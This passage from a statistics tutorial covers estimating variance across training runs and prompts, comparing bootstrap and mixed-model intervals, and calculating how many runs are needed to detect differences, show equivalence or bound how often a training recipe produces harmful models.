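B is the between-run variance, and W in the simpler two-variance formula combines the other three variances. The term P/m doesn't contain G, the number of runs, so adding runs can't reduce it. This term drops out if the claim covers only these prompts.

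Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics long used for test scores and ratings, estimates these variances from one study and uses them to design the next. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) applied it to a reinforcement learning task: finding a red ball in a small grid world while seeing only the nearby squares. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and a simple network without it from the same 30 seeds, tested every run on the same 64 maps, which play the role of prompts, and then replayed each trained model three more times with new random choices.

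Repeated answers from one model to one prompt differ only by chance, so their spread gives E. The differences that remain after removing each model's average and each prompt's average contain both I and some of this chance variation, so subtracting the chance variation leaves I. The same procedure then gives B and P. If a subtraction gives a negative estimate, researchers usually report zero. If each model answers each prompt only once, researchers can't separate I from E.

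For the simple network's success rate, the estimates were B = 0.0032, P = 0.0911, I = 0.0184 and E = 0.1313. The variance in difficulty between maps was therefore about 28 times the variance in skill between runs. With 64 maps, P/m alone gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval for new maps extends at least 7.4 points each way, however many models the researcher trains. For the gap between the two networks, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that 21 seeds are enough for an interval of ±5 points on these 64 maps, but that a claim about new maps would take 178. Adding maps is much more efficient than adding seeds. By the same formula, 256 maps and 13 seeds would give ±5 points for the simple network on new maps, a precision that no number of seeds can reach with 64 maps.

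The best use of extra compute also depends on the measure. Luck in the test accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds in the memory network's success rate, but 76% of the variance in a yes/no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task. Replaying the same models changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 memory networks. Extra replays would therefore make the verdict more reliable but do little to improve the estimate of the success rate. A label such as "this run became misaligned" could be just as unstable if many runs score close to the threshold.

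### The nested bootstrap

The nested bootstrap, often called the hierarchical bootstrap, suits designs in which each run has its own prompts. The researcher draws G runs with replacement. For each run drawn, they draw m of its prompts with replacement and compute the score. Averaging these scores gives one bootstrap result. The cluster bootstrap resamples the runs but not the prompts within them.

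The second step counts the prompt noise twice. The observed run scores already differ partly because of their prompts, and redrawing the prompts adds that noise again. Apart from small corrections, the variance comes out as (B + 2W/m)/G instead of the correct (B + W/m)/G. In the earlier example of five runs with harmful-answer rates from 2 to 16%, the double counting hardly matters, because W/m is 0.5 and B is about 32. The nested bootstrap gives a standard error of 2.30 points and the cluster bootstrap 2.28.

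Sources differ on whether to redraw the inner level. For fine-tuning runs nested within pretraining runs, Sellam and colleagues recommend against it and instead average over all the fine-tuning runs. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated classifiers tested on several texts from each person, where people correspond to runs and texts to prompts. The nested bootstrap was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap with about 30 texts per person, but too cautious with about three.

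The variance formula explains both results. With 20 people and Anglin's variances, the nested bootstrap overstates the variance by about 15% with 30 texts and 43% with three. With 20 people, using the t-distribution instead of the normal distribution would widen an interval as much as a 14% increase in variance would. The bootstrap's percentiles lack this correction. With 30 texts, the double counting roughly offsets the missing correction, but the two errors would not cancel in every study.

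### The crossed Multi-Bootstrap

When all runs answer the same prompts, the scores form a grid with a column for each run and a row for each prompt. For this design, Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which draws columns and rows independently. Each repetition has four steps:

1. Draw G runs with replacement.
2. Draw m prompts with replacement, once for all runs.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn prompts.
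4. Average the scores over the drawn runs.

Sharing the same draw of prompts across runs is essential. A nested bootstrap would draw different prompts for each run, so prompt difficulty would average out across runs. In the actual study, prompt difficulty doesn't average out, because a hard prompt lowers every run's score.

The Multi-Bootstrap has its own form of double counting. Redrawing runs alone captures (B + I/m)/G, where I now includes the luck of single answers. Redrawing prompts alone captures (P + I/G)/m. Redrawing both also adds a further I/(Gm) from their combination. The total is

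B/G + P/m + 3I/(Gm)

so the method counts the interaction noise three times. Knopov and Shvai cite the statisticians McCullagh and Owen for this result. If runs and prompts differ only through such noise, the standard error is √3, or 1.7 times, the correct value. If runs or prompts have substantial effects of their own, the excess is small.

The variances that Reveron-Fonseca estimated for the simple network show how these methods compare. The table assumes 30 runs, 64 shared maps and one attempt per map, and ignores the bootstrap's small-sample shortfall:

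| Calculation | Standard error (percentage points) | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw runs only | 1.4 | New runs on these 64 maps |
| Redraw maps only | 3.9 | These 30 models on new maps |
| Nested bootstrap | 1.8 | None, because the maps are shared |
| Multi-Bootstrap | 4.2 | New runs on new maps |
| Variance formula | 4.0 | New runs on new maps |

The nested bootstrap gives less than half the correct value for new maps, while the Multi-Bootstrap is only slightly too cautious.

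Giving each run its own 64 maps would have improved the estimate far more than any choice of method. The maps' difficulty would average out over 1,920 maps, and the standard error for new maps would fall from 4.0 to 1.5 points with no extra training or testing. An ordinary t-interval on the run scores would then apply to new maps. To compare two recipes, a researcher can test both runs in each pair on the same prompts, with a fresh set for each pair. This works when prompts are plentiful, as when a program generates them, but not for a benchmark with a few hundred handwritten items.

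### Paired and unpaired comparisons

Sellam and colleagues distinguish three kinds of comparison. In a paired comparison, each run of the new recipe starts from the same pretrained model as one run of the old. The Multi-Bootstrap then uses the same draw of runs and prompts for both recipes, so the variation they share cancels. In an unpaired comparison, it draws the runs separately for each recipe but still uses the same prompts for both. This treats the two recipes' errors as uncorrelated, which is cautious unless runs with the same seed tend to deviate in opposite directions. When the baseline is a single published model, Sellam and colleagues advise computing an interval for the new recipe only and reporting where the baseline falls, since one model can't show how much results vary between runs of its recipe.

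They applied the first two to gender bias in BERT, measured across 60 occupations. One treatment continued training 25 existing models on text with randomly swapped pronouns. It lowered the bias correlation by 0.162 in the paired analysis (p = 0.001). A second treatment trained 25 new models on such text from the start and lowered the correlation by 0.064 more than the first, but the unpaired analysis gave p = 0.132. Redrawing only the runs gave p = 0.005, and redrawing only the occupations gave p = 0.053.

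Sellam and colleagues take the smaller p-values as a warning that ignoring either source leads to overconfidence. They are right if the claim is about occupations in general. If it is only about these 60 occupations, the relevant p-value is 0.005, which is decent evidence that training from the start reduced the bias further. Training more models would do little to answer the general question, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 60 occupations.

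Their proof that the method works assumes that the numbers of runs and prompts both grow without limit. The interaction noise then becomes negligible, so counting it three times doesn't matter. The proof doesn't cover studies with three runs, where redrawing runs understates the variance between them, just as it does in the cluster bootstrap. Knopov and Shvai show that with two runs per recipe and almost no prompt noise, a nominal 95% interval for the difference between two equally good recipes includes zero only two-thirds of the time.

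### Regression with random effects

A mixed-effects regression can do more than a bootstrap of averages. It can handle missing answers, adjust for prompt type and estimate each variance separately. Generalized linear mixed models extend this method to outcomes such as yes/no answers, and Future Ethics quotes the NIST report as calling them a promising basis for evaluation statistics.

To compare recipes, the model needs a fixed effect for the recipe and a random recipe-by-prompt effect alongside the run, prompt and run-by-prompt effects. The recipe-by-prompt effect represents the advantage a recipe gets from prompts that happen to suit it. If this effect has variance Q for each recipe, it adds 2Q/m to the variance of the difference between two recipes tested on the same m prompts, however many runs there are. A model without it can produce a narrow interval for "prompts in general" that applies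 only to the benchmark. For a claim about the benchmark itself, the researcher can treat the prompt and recipe-by-prompt effects as fixed.

In these models, run effects are usually assumed to follow a bell curve. For yes/no answers, the curve applies to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of a harmful answer divided by the chance of a harmless one. This keeps predicted rates between 0 and 100%. But, as with the earlier log-scale interval, the main estimate then describes a typical run (about 4.6% in the five-run example). Estimating the average across runs (6%) takes an extra calculation.

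### Pooling one estimate per run

Random-effects pooling, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, needs only an estimate and a standard error (SE) from each run. It attributes any variation beyond what the standard errors predict to a between-run variance, τ², which is commonly estimated with the DerSimonian–Laird formula. Each run then gets the weight 1/(SE² + τ²). With few runs, the Knapp–Hartung correction bases the confidence interval on the observed spread around the pooled average and on the t-distribution.

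Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, used this method for a neural network that turns borrowers' payment histories into inputs for a credit model. Across five training seeds, the network raised AUROC on mortgages from the 2007–2009 crisis by 0.0152 to 0.0213. The pooled gain was 0.0170, with a 95% interval of 0.0139 to 0.0200 and an estimated τ of 0.002. Tan warns that the interval is too narrow because all five seeds shared the same test loans, and averaging over seeds doesn't remove the error those loans cause. In several other comparisons the estimate of τ was zero, which Tan interprets as no detectable difference between the five seeds rather than evidence that seeds don't differ.

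Pooling can mislead when the outcome is a rate. In the five-run example, the run with 2% harmful answers has a much smaller standard error than the run with 16%. Weighting runs only by their precision, without τ², would therefore give the worst run the least weight, which is bad in a safety study. The average would be 3.8%, with an interval of 3.3 to 4.3%. With τ² in the weights, the pooled rate is 5.8%, and the Knapp–Hartung interval is −1.1 to 12.8%. The plain t-interval was −1.1 to 13.1%, so for five equally tested runs the two methods give almost the same interval.

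### Bayesian models and the prior on between-run variance

A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same structure as a mixed-effects model but adds a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before we see the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution for every unknown, including the between-run variance. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluations, from question-answering benchmarks to tests of agents.

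A later study with the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared Bayesian models with the cluster bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount and distribution of the data. This stability is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a strong prior also makes estimates stable.

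The evaluation statistics toolkit described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses non-Bayesian methods for now. The paper acknowledges that Bayesian methods handle small samples in a more principled way and match how people already misinterpret confidence intervals.

With three runs, the prior on the between-run variance can determine most of the result, because the data rule out very few values of that variance. If run scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it.

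Suppose three runs give harmful answers to 3, 4 and 5% of a set of prompts so large that prompt noise is negligible. The standard deviation of these rates is 1 percentage point. The table shows 95% intervals for the recipe's average under different priors, both for these three runs and for 30 runs with the same mean and standard deviation. Each informative prior has four degrees of freedom, so it counts as much as the spread among five earlier runs.

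| Prior on the between-run standard deviation | Interval from 3 runs | Interval from 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard uninformative prior | 1.5 to 6.5% | 3.6 to 4.4% |
| Centred near 0.5 points | 3.0 to 5.0% | 3.6 to 4.4% |
| Centred near 5 points | −1.8 to 9.8% | 3.3 to 4.7% |

The uninformative prior reproduces the t-interval exactly. With three runs, switching between the other two priors changes the interval's width almost sixfold on the same data. With 30 runs, it changes the width about twofold, and all three intervals would support much the same conclusion.

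Such a prior is acceptable if it comes from evidence about similar training. A laboratory that has already trained a dozen models with nearly the same recipe can base the prior on how much their scores varied. A prior from a different kind of training or measure is much harder to justify, for example using the small spread in benchmark accuracy to predict the spread in jailbreak rates. The researcher should fix the prior before seeing the results and show how the interval changes under other reasonable priors. If the conclusion holds only under the narrow prior, it depends on that prior, because the three runs alone don't support it.

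### What a model can't add to three runs

For a single recipe studied in isolation, none of these methods can extract information that three runs don't contain. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) had four runs per setting and computed all 256 possible bootstrap resamples. Many of these contain the same runs in a different order, so only 35 combinations are distinct. The paper treats its intervals as descriptive only, because four runs are too few to estimate reliably how runs vary in general. It also lists each run's result, so readers can see whether one run drives the average.

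Resampling prompts along with runs makes the bootstrap distribution smoother but adds no information about unseen runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared ways of compressing language models, using five seeds and resampling seeds and test items together. In three of eight comparisons, the better method varied between individual seeds, but the same method had the better five-seed average in more than 95% of resamples. According to the paper, this bounds the stability of the observed average but doesn't show that five seeds are enough in general.

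A hierarchical model can, however, use information from outside the three runs. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, each of 25 datasets had three pretraining runs. Three runs give two degrees of freedom for estimating their spread, and all 25 groups give 50. If the spread is about the same for every dataset, the hierarchical model can estimate it from all 75 runs, and the multiplier for a 95% interval drops from 4.30 to 2.01. The interval for each dataset is then about half as wide on average, without any extra training.

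That gain depends on the spread being similar across datasets, and three runs per dataset are too few to check this for any one of them. It also improves only what we know about the average, so a good estimate of the usual spread won't reveal occasional bad runs if none were among the three.

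## How the intervals perform in simulations and reanalyses

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true value, generates many artificial studies and counts how many of their intervals contain that value. This measures coverage directly, which a real study can't do because its true value is unknown. Real studies can still show how much the results of two methods differ on the same data.

### Two recipes and one test set

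Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons between two training recipes for models that detect unusual inputs. They judged each model by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unusual item above a random normal one. Every run scored the same 2,000 normal and 2,000 unusual items. In most settings both recipes had the same average AUROC, so a 95% interval for the difference should have contained zero 95% of the time.

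The main 15 settings combined five numbers of runs per recipe (2, 3, 5, 8 and 12) with three standard deviations of the true AUROC between runs (0.002, 0.005 and 0.01). The scores that two runs gave the same item had a correlation of 0.8, similar to what Knopov and Shvai had measured in real models. Another 16 settings changed this correlation, the average AUROC or the true difference. For each of the 31 settings, they generated 1,000 studies and computed two intervals per study, one from a naive bootstrap that resampled only items and one from a two-level bootstrap that resampled runs and items, as the Multi-Bootstrap does.

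With the largest between-run variance, the naive interval contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, whether there were two runs per recipe or twelve. More runs didn't help because the naive bootstrap misses the same fraction of the variance regardless of the number of runs. An item that is hard for every run affects both recipes equally, so it drops out of the difference. The remaining error comes from the between-run variance, B, and from item noise specific to each run, which adds variance J to that run's score. With G runs per recipe, the variance of the difference is 2(B + J)/G, but the naive bootstrap includes only 2J/G. The interval is therefore √(J/(B + J)) times as wide as it should be, whatever the value of G.

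In this setting B is 0.01² = 0.0001 and J is about 0.000017, so the factor is 0.38. The interval therefore extends 0.75 true standard errors each way instead of 1.96. A normally distributed estimate falls within that distance of the true value 55% of the time, which is almost exactly the coverage in the simulation. The same calculation gives about 79% coverage for the middle between-run variance and 92% for the smallest, so the naive interval is only slightly too narrow when the runs hardly differ.

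### Two opposite errors in the two-level bootstrap

The two-level bootstrap did much better. When between-run variance was largest, its intervals covered the true difference 83.5% of the time with two runs per recipe and 94 to 95% of the time with five to eight. When the variance was smallest, they covered it 98 to 100% of the time, so they were too wide.

The figure for two runs is low because the bootstrap measures the spread of the runs around their own average, which is usually closer to them than the recipe's true average is. Suppose two runs have scores that differ by d. Each is d/2 from their average, so the bootstrap estimates the variance of a single run as d²/4. But the variances of two independent runs add, so d² is 2B on average (ignoring item noise), and d²/4 is only B/2, half of the true variance. By the same argument, the bootstrap captures (n − 1)/n of the variance on average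 with n runs, so it misses a third with three runs and a fifth with five.

The opposite error is that resampling both runs and items counts the run-specific item noise about three times. Putting the two together gives

bootstrap variance / true variance = [(1 − 1/G)B + (3 − 2/G)J] / (B + J)

The next table compares this ratio with the simulated coverage at the largest between-run variance. A higher correlation between runs' item scores means less run-specific noise, so J is smaller.

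| Runs per recipe | Correlation of item scores | Variance ratio from the formula | Simulated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 91.2% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 83.5% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 72.5% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.06 | about 94% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 89.7% |

Coverage stays below 95% even where the ratio is close to 1, because the bootstrap doesn't account for the error in estimating the spread from only a few runs. As J goes to zero, coverage with two runs per recipe falls towards the two-thirds given earlier. In that limit, the interval contains zero only if the two recipes' ranges overlap, which happens in four of the six possible orders of two A runs and two B runs.

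Coverage with five runs is good partly by coincidence, because the overcounted item noise makes up for the missing fifth of B. Knopov and Shvai simulated only one size of test set. By the formula, five times as many items would cut J to a fifth and lower coverage with five runs to about 90%, as in the last row, so researchers with very large benchmarks can't count on 94%.

When the runs hardly differ, the overcounting dominates. With the smallest between-run variance, J is about four times B, and with 12 runs the bootstrap's standard error is about 1.6 times the correct one. The resulting interval is too wide, so it is conservative but can hide a real difference.

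### The t-interval and its weak point

For three runs or fewer, Knopov and Shvai recommend Welch's t-interval on the run scores, which allows the two recipes to have different variances. It kept to its nominal error rate in their simulations with equal variances, but it is very wide. For their own two recipes, with two real runs each, the 95% two-level interval for the difference in AUROC was −0.005 to 0.016, while the t-interval was −0.032 to 0.043 even at the 90% level.

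They also tested the t-interval on run scores that don't follow a bell curve, using it to decide whether two recipes were equivalent within a margin. When the true difference equals the margin, this test should wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time. The rate never exceeded 5.3% for skewed or heavy-tailed simulated scores, or 5.5% for samples from 1,000 real image classifiers, a minority of which had trained badly. This is reassuring for five or more runs, but less informative for two or three, because the interval is then often too wide for the test to declare equivalence.

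Rare failures are a bigger problem. Suppose one run in 20 produces a model that gives harmful answers to half of all prompts, while models from the other runs do so for about 2%. The recipe's average is 4.4%, but 77% of five-run samples (0.95⁵) contain no bad run, so the intervals can't include that average much more than 23% of the time, whichever method the researcher uses. Knopov and Shvai warn about this case and advise looking at the individual run scores first, though researchers can't rule out rare failures from a few good runs.

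### Texts from the same people

Anglin's simulated classifier, tested on texts from 5 to 50 people, was right 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. That gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. With about 30 texts per person, intervals that treated all texts as independent covered the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The design effect explains this, because it is 1 + 29 × 0.11, or about 4.2, which makes the intervals about half as wide as they should be and the expected coverage 66%. With three texts per person, the design effect is 1.2, and a bootstrap that treated texts as independent covered the true accuracy about 92% of the time.

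With 20 people and 30 texts each, the cluster bootstrap interval contained the true value in 91.7% of simulations and the hierarchical bootstrap interval in 94.7%. For both methods, Anglin added an artificial person with one correct and one incorrect classification to stabilise results near 100%. A formula-based interval had 94.7% coverage when it combined the design effect with the t-distribution, and 93.0% without the t-distribution. With three texts per person, coverage was close to 95% for the cluster bootstrap and consistently above 95% for the hierarchical bootstrap.

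Training runs usually share prompts, whereas Anglin's people each wrote their own texts. Training studies also rarely have 20 runs, but they often have a thousand prompts per run. With the same intraclass correlation and 1,000 separate prompts per run, treating all answers as independent would give about 15% coverage. The hierarchical bootstrap would also lose its advantage, because a thousand prompts leave almost no noise to count twice. With five normally distributed run scores, both bootstraps would have about 85% coverage. Adding the artificial extra person wouldn't help much, since two answers carry almost no weight among 5,000.

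### Both intervals on the same real results

In *Commutator Memory*, a language model was trained on two datasets in both orders, and one of the resulting models was then edited to close the performance gap between them. For each pair of datasets, the paper reports two intervals for the average share of the gap closed, one from resampling trials and one from resampling seeds. All six trial-level intervals exclude zero, but only three of the six seed-level intervals do. For one pair, the trial-level interval was 0.56 to 0.77 and the seed-level interval was 0.43 to 0.77. For another, they were 0.25 to 0.78 and −2.31 to 0.83. With only three seeds, one bad seed can make the seed-level interval this wide.

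The choice made much less difference when the paper pooled all six pairs. Resampling trials gave an interval of 0.51 to 0.66, and resampling seeds gave one of 0.47 to 0.68, which is about a third wider. The pooled average draws on 18 combinations of pair and seed, so one bad seed has less influence. But all the runs start from the same pretrained model, so even the wider interval covers only variation in these short updates.

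A larger disagreement appears in a study of heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image a model's prediction depends on. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) compared a new kind of heatmap with a standard one by deleting the pixels each ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed. They trained five models to estimate where a person is looking and ten to estimate an object's orientation, five at each of two sizes. The t-intervals below are calculated from their published means and standard deviations or p-values. A positive difference favours the new heatmap.

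| Comparison | 95% interval from resampling images (degrees) | 95% t-interval on five runs (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze, 10% of pixels deleted | 1.88 to 2.07 | 1.39 to 2.55 |
| Gaze, 70% deleted | −0.01 to 0.14 | −0.97 to 1.09 |
| Gaze, 90% deleted | −0.39 to −0.32 | −1.44 to 0.74 |
| Object orientation, smaller network | 8.31 to 9.24 | 3.0 to 14.5 |
| Object orientation, larger network | 7.22 to 7.86 | about −2 to 17 |

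For gaze with 10% of pixels deleted, the run-level interval is about six times as wide as the image-level interval, but the new heatmap is better under both. With 90% deleted, resampling images seems to show that the standard heatmap is better, but the run-level interval includes differences in either direction. For the larger orientation network, resampling images seems to show that the new heatmap is better, but the run-level interval again includes both directions. The new heatmap is better by 6 to 19 degrees in four of the five runs, and the standard heatmap is better by 2 degrees in the other. The image-level interval is still less than a degree wide, because it describes how these five models would perform on new images and is a very poor guide to how a sixth model would perform.

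Bin Zaqy and Bent had also tested a single gaze model before training the five. Averaged over all amounts of deletion, the new heatmap's advantage was 23% in that model, larger than in any of the five later models, where it ranged from 5.2% to 22.5%.

Resampling items can also give the wider interval. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 retrained copies of BERT on a sentiment test with 872 items. On 82% of the items, all 25 copies were correct, and the standard deviation of their accuracies was only 0.49 percentage points. The standard error of their average accuracy is therefore about 0.1 points for new runs on the same items. Resampling the items gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, because the copies tend to fail on the same ones. The item-level interval would be about eight times too wide for a claim about this training recipe on this test, while the run-level interval would be far too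 narrow for a claim about sentiment in general.

The final table compares the methods by number of runs and main source of noise. The first four rows give coverage for the difference between two recipes in Knopov and Shvai's main settings. Figures marked ≈ come from the formulas for roughly normal run scores, and the other percentages from the simulations. The last row uses the rare-failure example above.

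| Main source of noise | Runs per recipe | Naive bootstrap | Cluster bootstrap | Two-level bootstrap | Run-level t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large differences between runs | 2 | 53% | ≈67% | 83.5% | ≈95% |
| Large differences between runs | 5 | 53% | ≈88% | about 94% | ≈95% |
| Item noise specific to each run | 2 | ≈92% | ≈67% | 98% | ≈95% |
| Item noise specific to each run | 12 | ≈92% | ≈93% | about 100% | ≈95% |
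| Prompts that happen to suit one recipe (claim about new prompts) | Any | About right | Too narrow | About right with many prompts | Too narrow |
| One run in 20 fails badly | 5 | ≈23% at most | ≈23% at most | ≈23% at most | ≈23% at most |

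## Calculating how many runs a claim needs

Claims about the same recipe, using the same test, can need anywhere from one run to several hundred. One run can prove that a recipe sometimes produces a harmful model. It takes 59 runs without a harmful model to show, with 95% confidence, that the recipe produces one in fewer than one run in 20.

### Showing that something can happen

If an outcome occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

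1 − (1 − p)^n

Five runs have a 67% chance of including an outcome that occurs in one run in five, a 23% chance if it occurs in one in 20, and a 5% chance if it occurs in one in 100. Raising the chance to 95% takes 14, 59 and 299 runs respectively.

One case is enough only if it is genuine, and searching many runs can turn up a false one. Suppose 20 models all give harmful answers to 2% of prompts, and a researcher tests each on 50 prompts. There is a 30% chance that at least one model gives four or more harmful answers, a measured rate of 8% or higher. Testing that model again on new prompts would show whether the high rate was due to chance, without any further training.

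### Detecting a difference between two recipes

Suppose the run scores of both recipes have standard deviation σ, and each recipe has n runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, 2.8 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

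runs per recipe ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, it takes 16 runs per recipe to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 to detect a gain of 3 points, and 99 to detect a gain of 2 points.

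Verma stresses that σ has to come from independent runs, because the variation between checkpoints of one run and the sampling error of the test measure different things. σ still includes the prompt noise in each run's score, so testing on more prompts lowers it somewhat. Changing the training can lower it much more. In one of Verma's comparisons, using a 4-bit number format instead of a 16-bit one cut σ to about a third, and the required runs from 56 to about 7. But this changes the training recipe, so a result from 4-bit runs might not hold for 16-bit training.

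The formula gives slightly too few runs because it treats σ as known. A t-test usually needs about one more run per recipe, for example 17 instead of 16 when the difference equals σ. This matters most when the formula gives a small number of runs. For a difference of 2σ it gives four runs per recipe, but four runs have only about 65% power, and it takes six to exceed 80%.

Testing many hypotheses further increases the number of runs needed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, uses up to 32 seeds and corrects for multiple tests within seven groups of up to 150 tests each. If each test must pass the strictest threshold, the factor of 16 rises to about 27 for ten tests and 39 for 150.

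In the earlier example, five runs gave harmful answers to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16% of prompts, a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Showing that another recipe with the same spread halves the average from 6% to 3% would take about 57 runs per recipe. Most of that spread comes from one bad run, but comparing how often bad runs occur would not reduce the number of runs needed. Detecting a drop from one bad run in five to one in 20 takes about 75 runs per recipe.

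### Pairing runs by seed

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) strongly recommends training both recipes from the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the matching formula for 80% power:

pairs ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of the differences / Δ)²

If scores from the same seed have correlation r, their differences have variance 2σ²(1 − r), so the comparison needs 16(1 − r)(σ/Δ)² pairs of runs. Compared with using unpaired seeds, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs, a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for simulated economies, where outcomes from the same seed are often positively correlated.

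Training runs that share a seed aren't always positively correlated. Knopov and Shvai compared image classifiers that differed in one setting and found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44 between runs with the same seed. At those values, one comparison would need 18 matched pairs (36 runs) instead of 14 unmatched runs per recipe (28 runs). With only ten pairs, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero, so the safest conclusion is that sharing seeds had no clear benefit. For copies of BERT that shared a pretraining seed, correlations ranged from −0.51 to 0.80, depending on the task and the comparison.

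Two recipes with the same seed may not share their random choices. If one recipe draws a few extra random numbers, all its later draws shift. Krishnamachari solves this in simulations by generating the shared randomness separately. In training, this could mean using one generator for data order and another for dropout.

Even with pairing, a study with very few runs can reliably detect only large differences. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares training methods with three paired seeds in eight settings. A t-test on three pairs reaches 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the differences.

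### Showing that two recipes are equivalent

To claim that two training recipes, A and B, are equivalent, a researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The null hypothesis of one is that A is worse than B by at least the margin, and the null hypothesis of the other is that A is better by at least the margin. The researcher declares equivalence only after rejecting both. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Krishnamachari recommends the stricter 95% interval.

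For recipes with no true difference, Knopov and Shvai's formula for 80% power is

runs per recipe ≥ 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)² / margin² ≈ 17 × (σ/margin)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of missing the margin on each side, 20% in total.

The earlier detector comparison used two runs per method and a margin of 0.01 AUROC. The estimated σ was 0.0080, so the standard error of the difference was also 0.0080. With so few runs the t-multiplier is 2.92, so the interval extends 0.023 each way, which is too wide to fit inside ±0.01. The study could have shown equivalence only if the runs' scores had happened to be unusually close together, which occurred about 3% of the time in a simulation based on these estimates. Reaching 80% power would take 12 runs per method.

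The figure of 12 runs is a best case, because it assumes that the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would give 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42. The next table shows how quickly the required number of runs grows. The last column is for a one-sided claim, which is often enough in safety work. For example, a company that switches to cheaper safety training needs to know that the new training isn't much worse, but doesn't need to rule out that it is better.

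| Difference or margin | Detect this difference | Equivalent (no true difference) | Equivalent (true difference is half the margin) | Not worse by more than the margin (no true difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 6 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| σ | 17 | 18 | 51 | 14 |
| σ/2 | 64 | 70 | 199 | 51 |

*Runs per recipe for 80% power.*

The number of runs a recipe needs can vary widely between tests. Across Knopov and Shvai's 25 copies of BERT, accuracy on three language tasks had standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Certifying that two recipes are equivalent to within one point takes about five runs per recipe on the first two tasks, the minimum Knopov and Shvai advise, and 636 per recipe on the third.

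Researchers can also overestimate how many runs they need. For a claim about one fixed test, the only variation to include in the formula is the spread of scores across runs. Adding the usual sampling error for a finite number of questions would have raised the requirement for the second task from 5 runs to 20.

Two recipes can differ significantly and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. On the first task, changing the learning rate shifted accuracy by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.52. The effect is clearly real, but too small to matter if the margin is one point.

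### Showing that a recipe almost never fails

None of these formulas measure how often a run goes badly. For that, the researcher defines failure by a bar, such as harmful answers to more than 10% of prompts, and counts the runs that miss it. If a share b of all possible runs fail, the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n runs is

Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j), for j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The exact binomial upper bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of b at which this chance falls to a chosen error level, such as 5%. Any higher failure rate would make so few failures too unlikely. The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the scores, only that runs are independent.

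If none of n runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − (error level)^(1/n). The minimum number of runs is the smallest n that keeps this bound at or below the tolerance, the highest acceptable failure rate. That minimum is 22 runs when the tolerance and the error level are both 10%, 59 when both are 5%, and 459 when both are 1%.

In the five-run example, the run with 16% harmful answers exceeds the 10% limit. With one failure in five runs, the 95% lower and upper bounds on the share of runs that fail are about 1% and 66%, so it remains very uncertain how common bad runs are. If the researcher had trained only the four good runs, the upper bound would still have been 53%, even though the t-interval for their mean rate of harmful answers is 1.4 to 5.6%.

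The same calculation applies to interpretability. If all nine seeds of a Pythia model develop a certain attention head, up to 28% of runs could still lack it, at 95% confidence.

These minimums are also optimistic, because they apply only if no run fails. Choi and colleagues calculated how often recipes with various true failure rates would pass when the tolerance and error level are both 10%. In 59 runs, a recipe can fail up to twice and still pass.

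| True failure rate | Passes with 22 runs | Passes with 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 98% |
| 3% | 51% | 74% |
| 5% | 32% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 1% | 0% |

Even a recipe that fails half as often as the tolerance allows needs 128 runs for an 80% chance of passing, so not passing does not show that a recipe is bad.

### The recipe-card experiment

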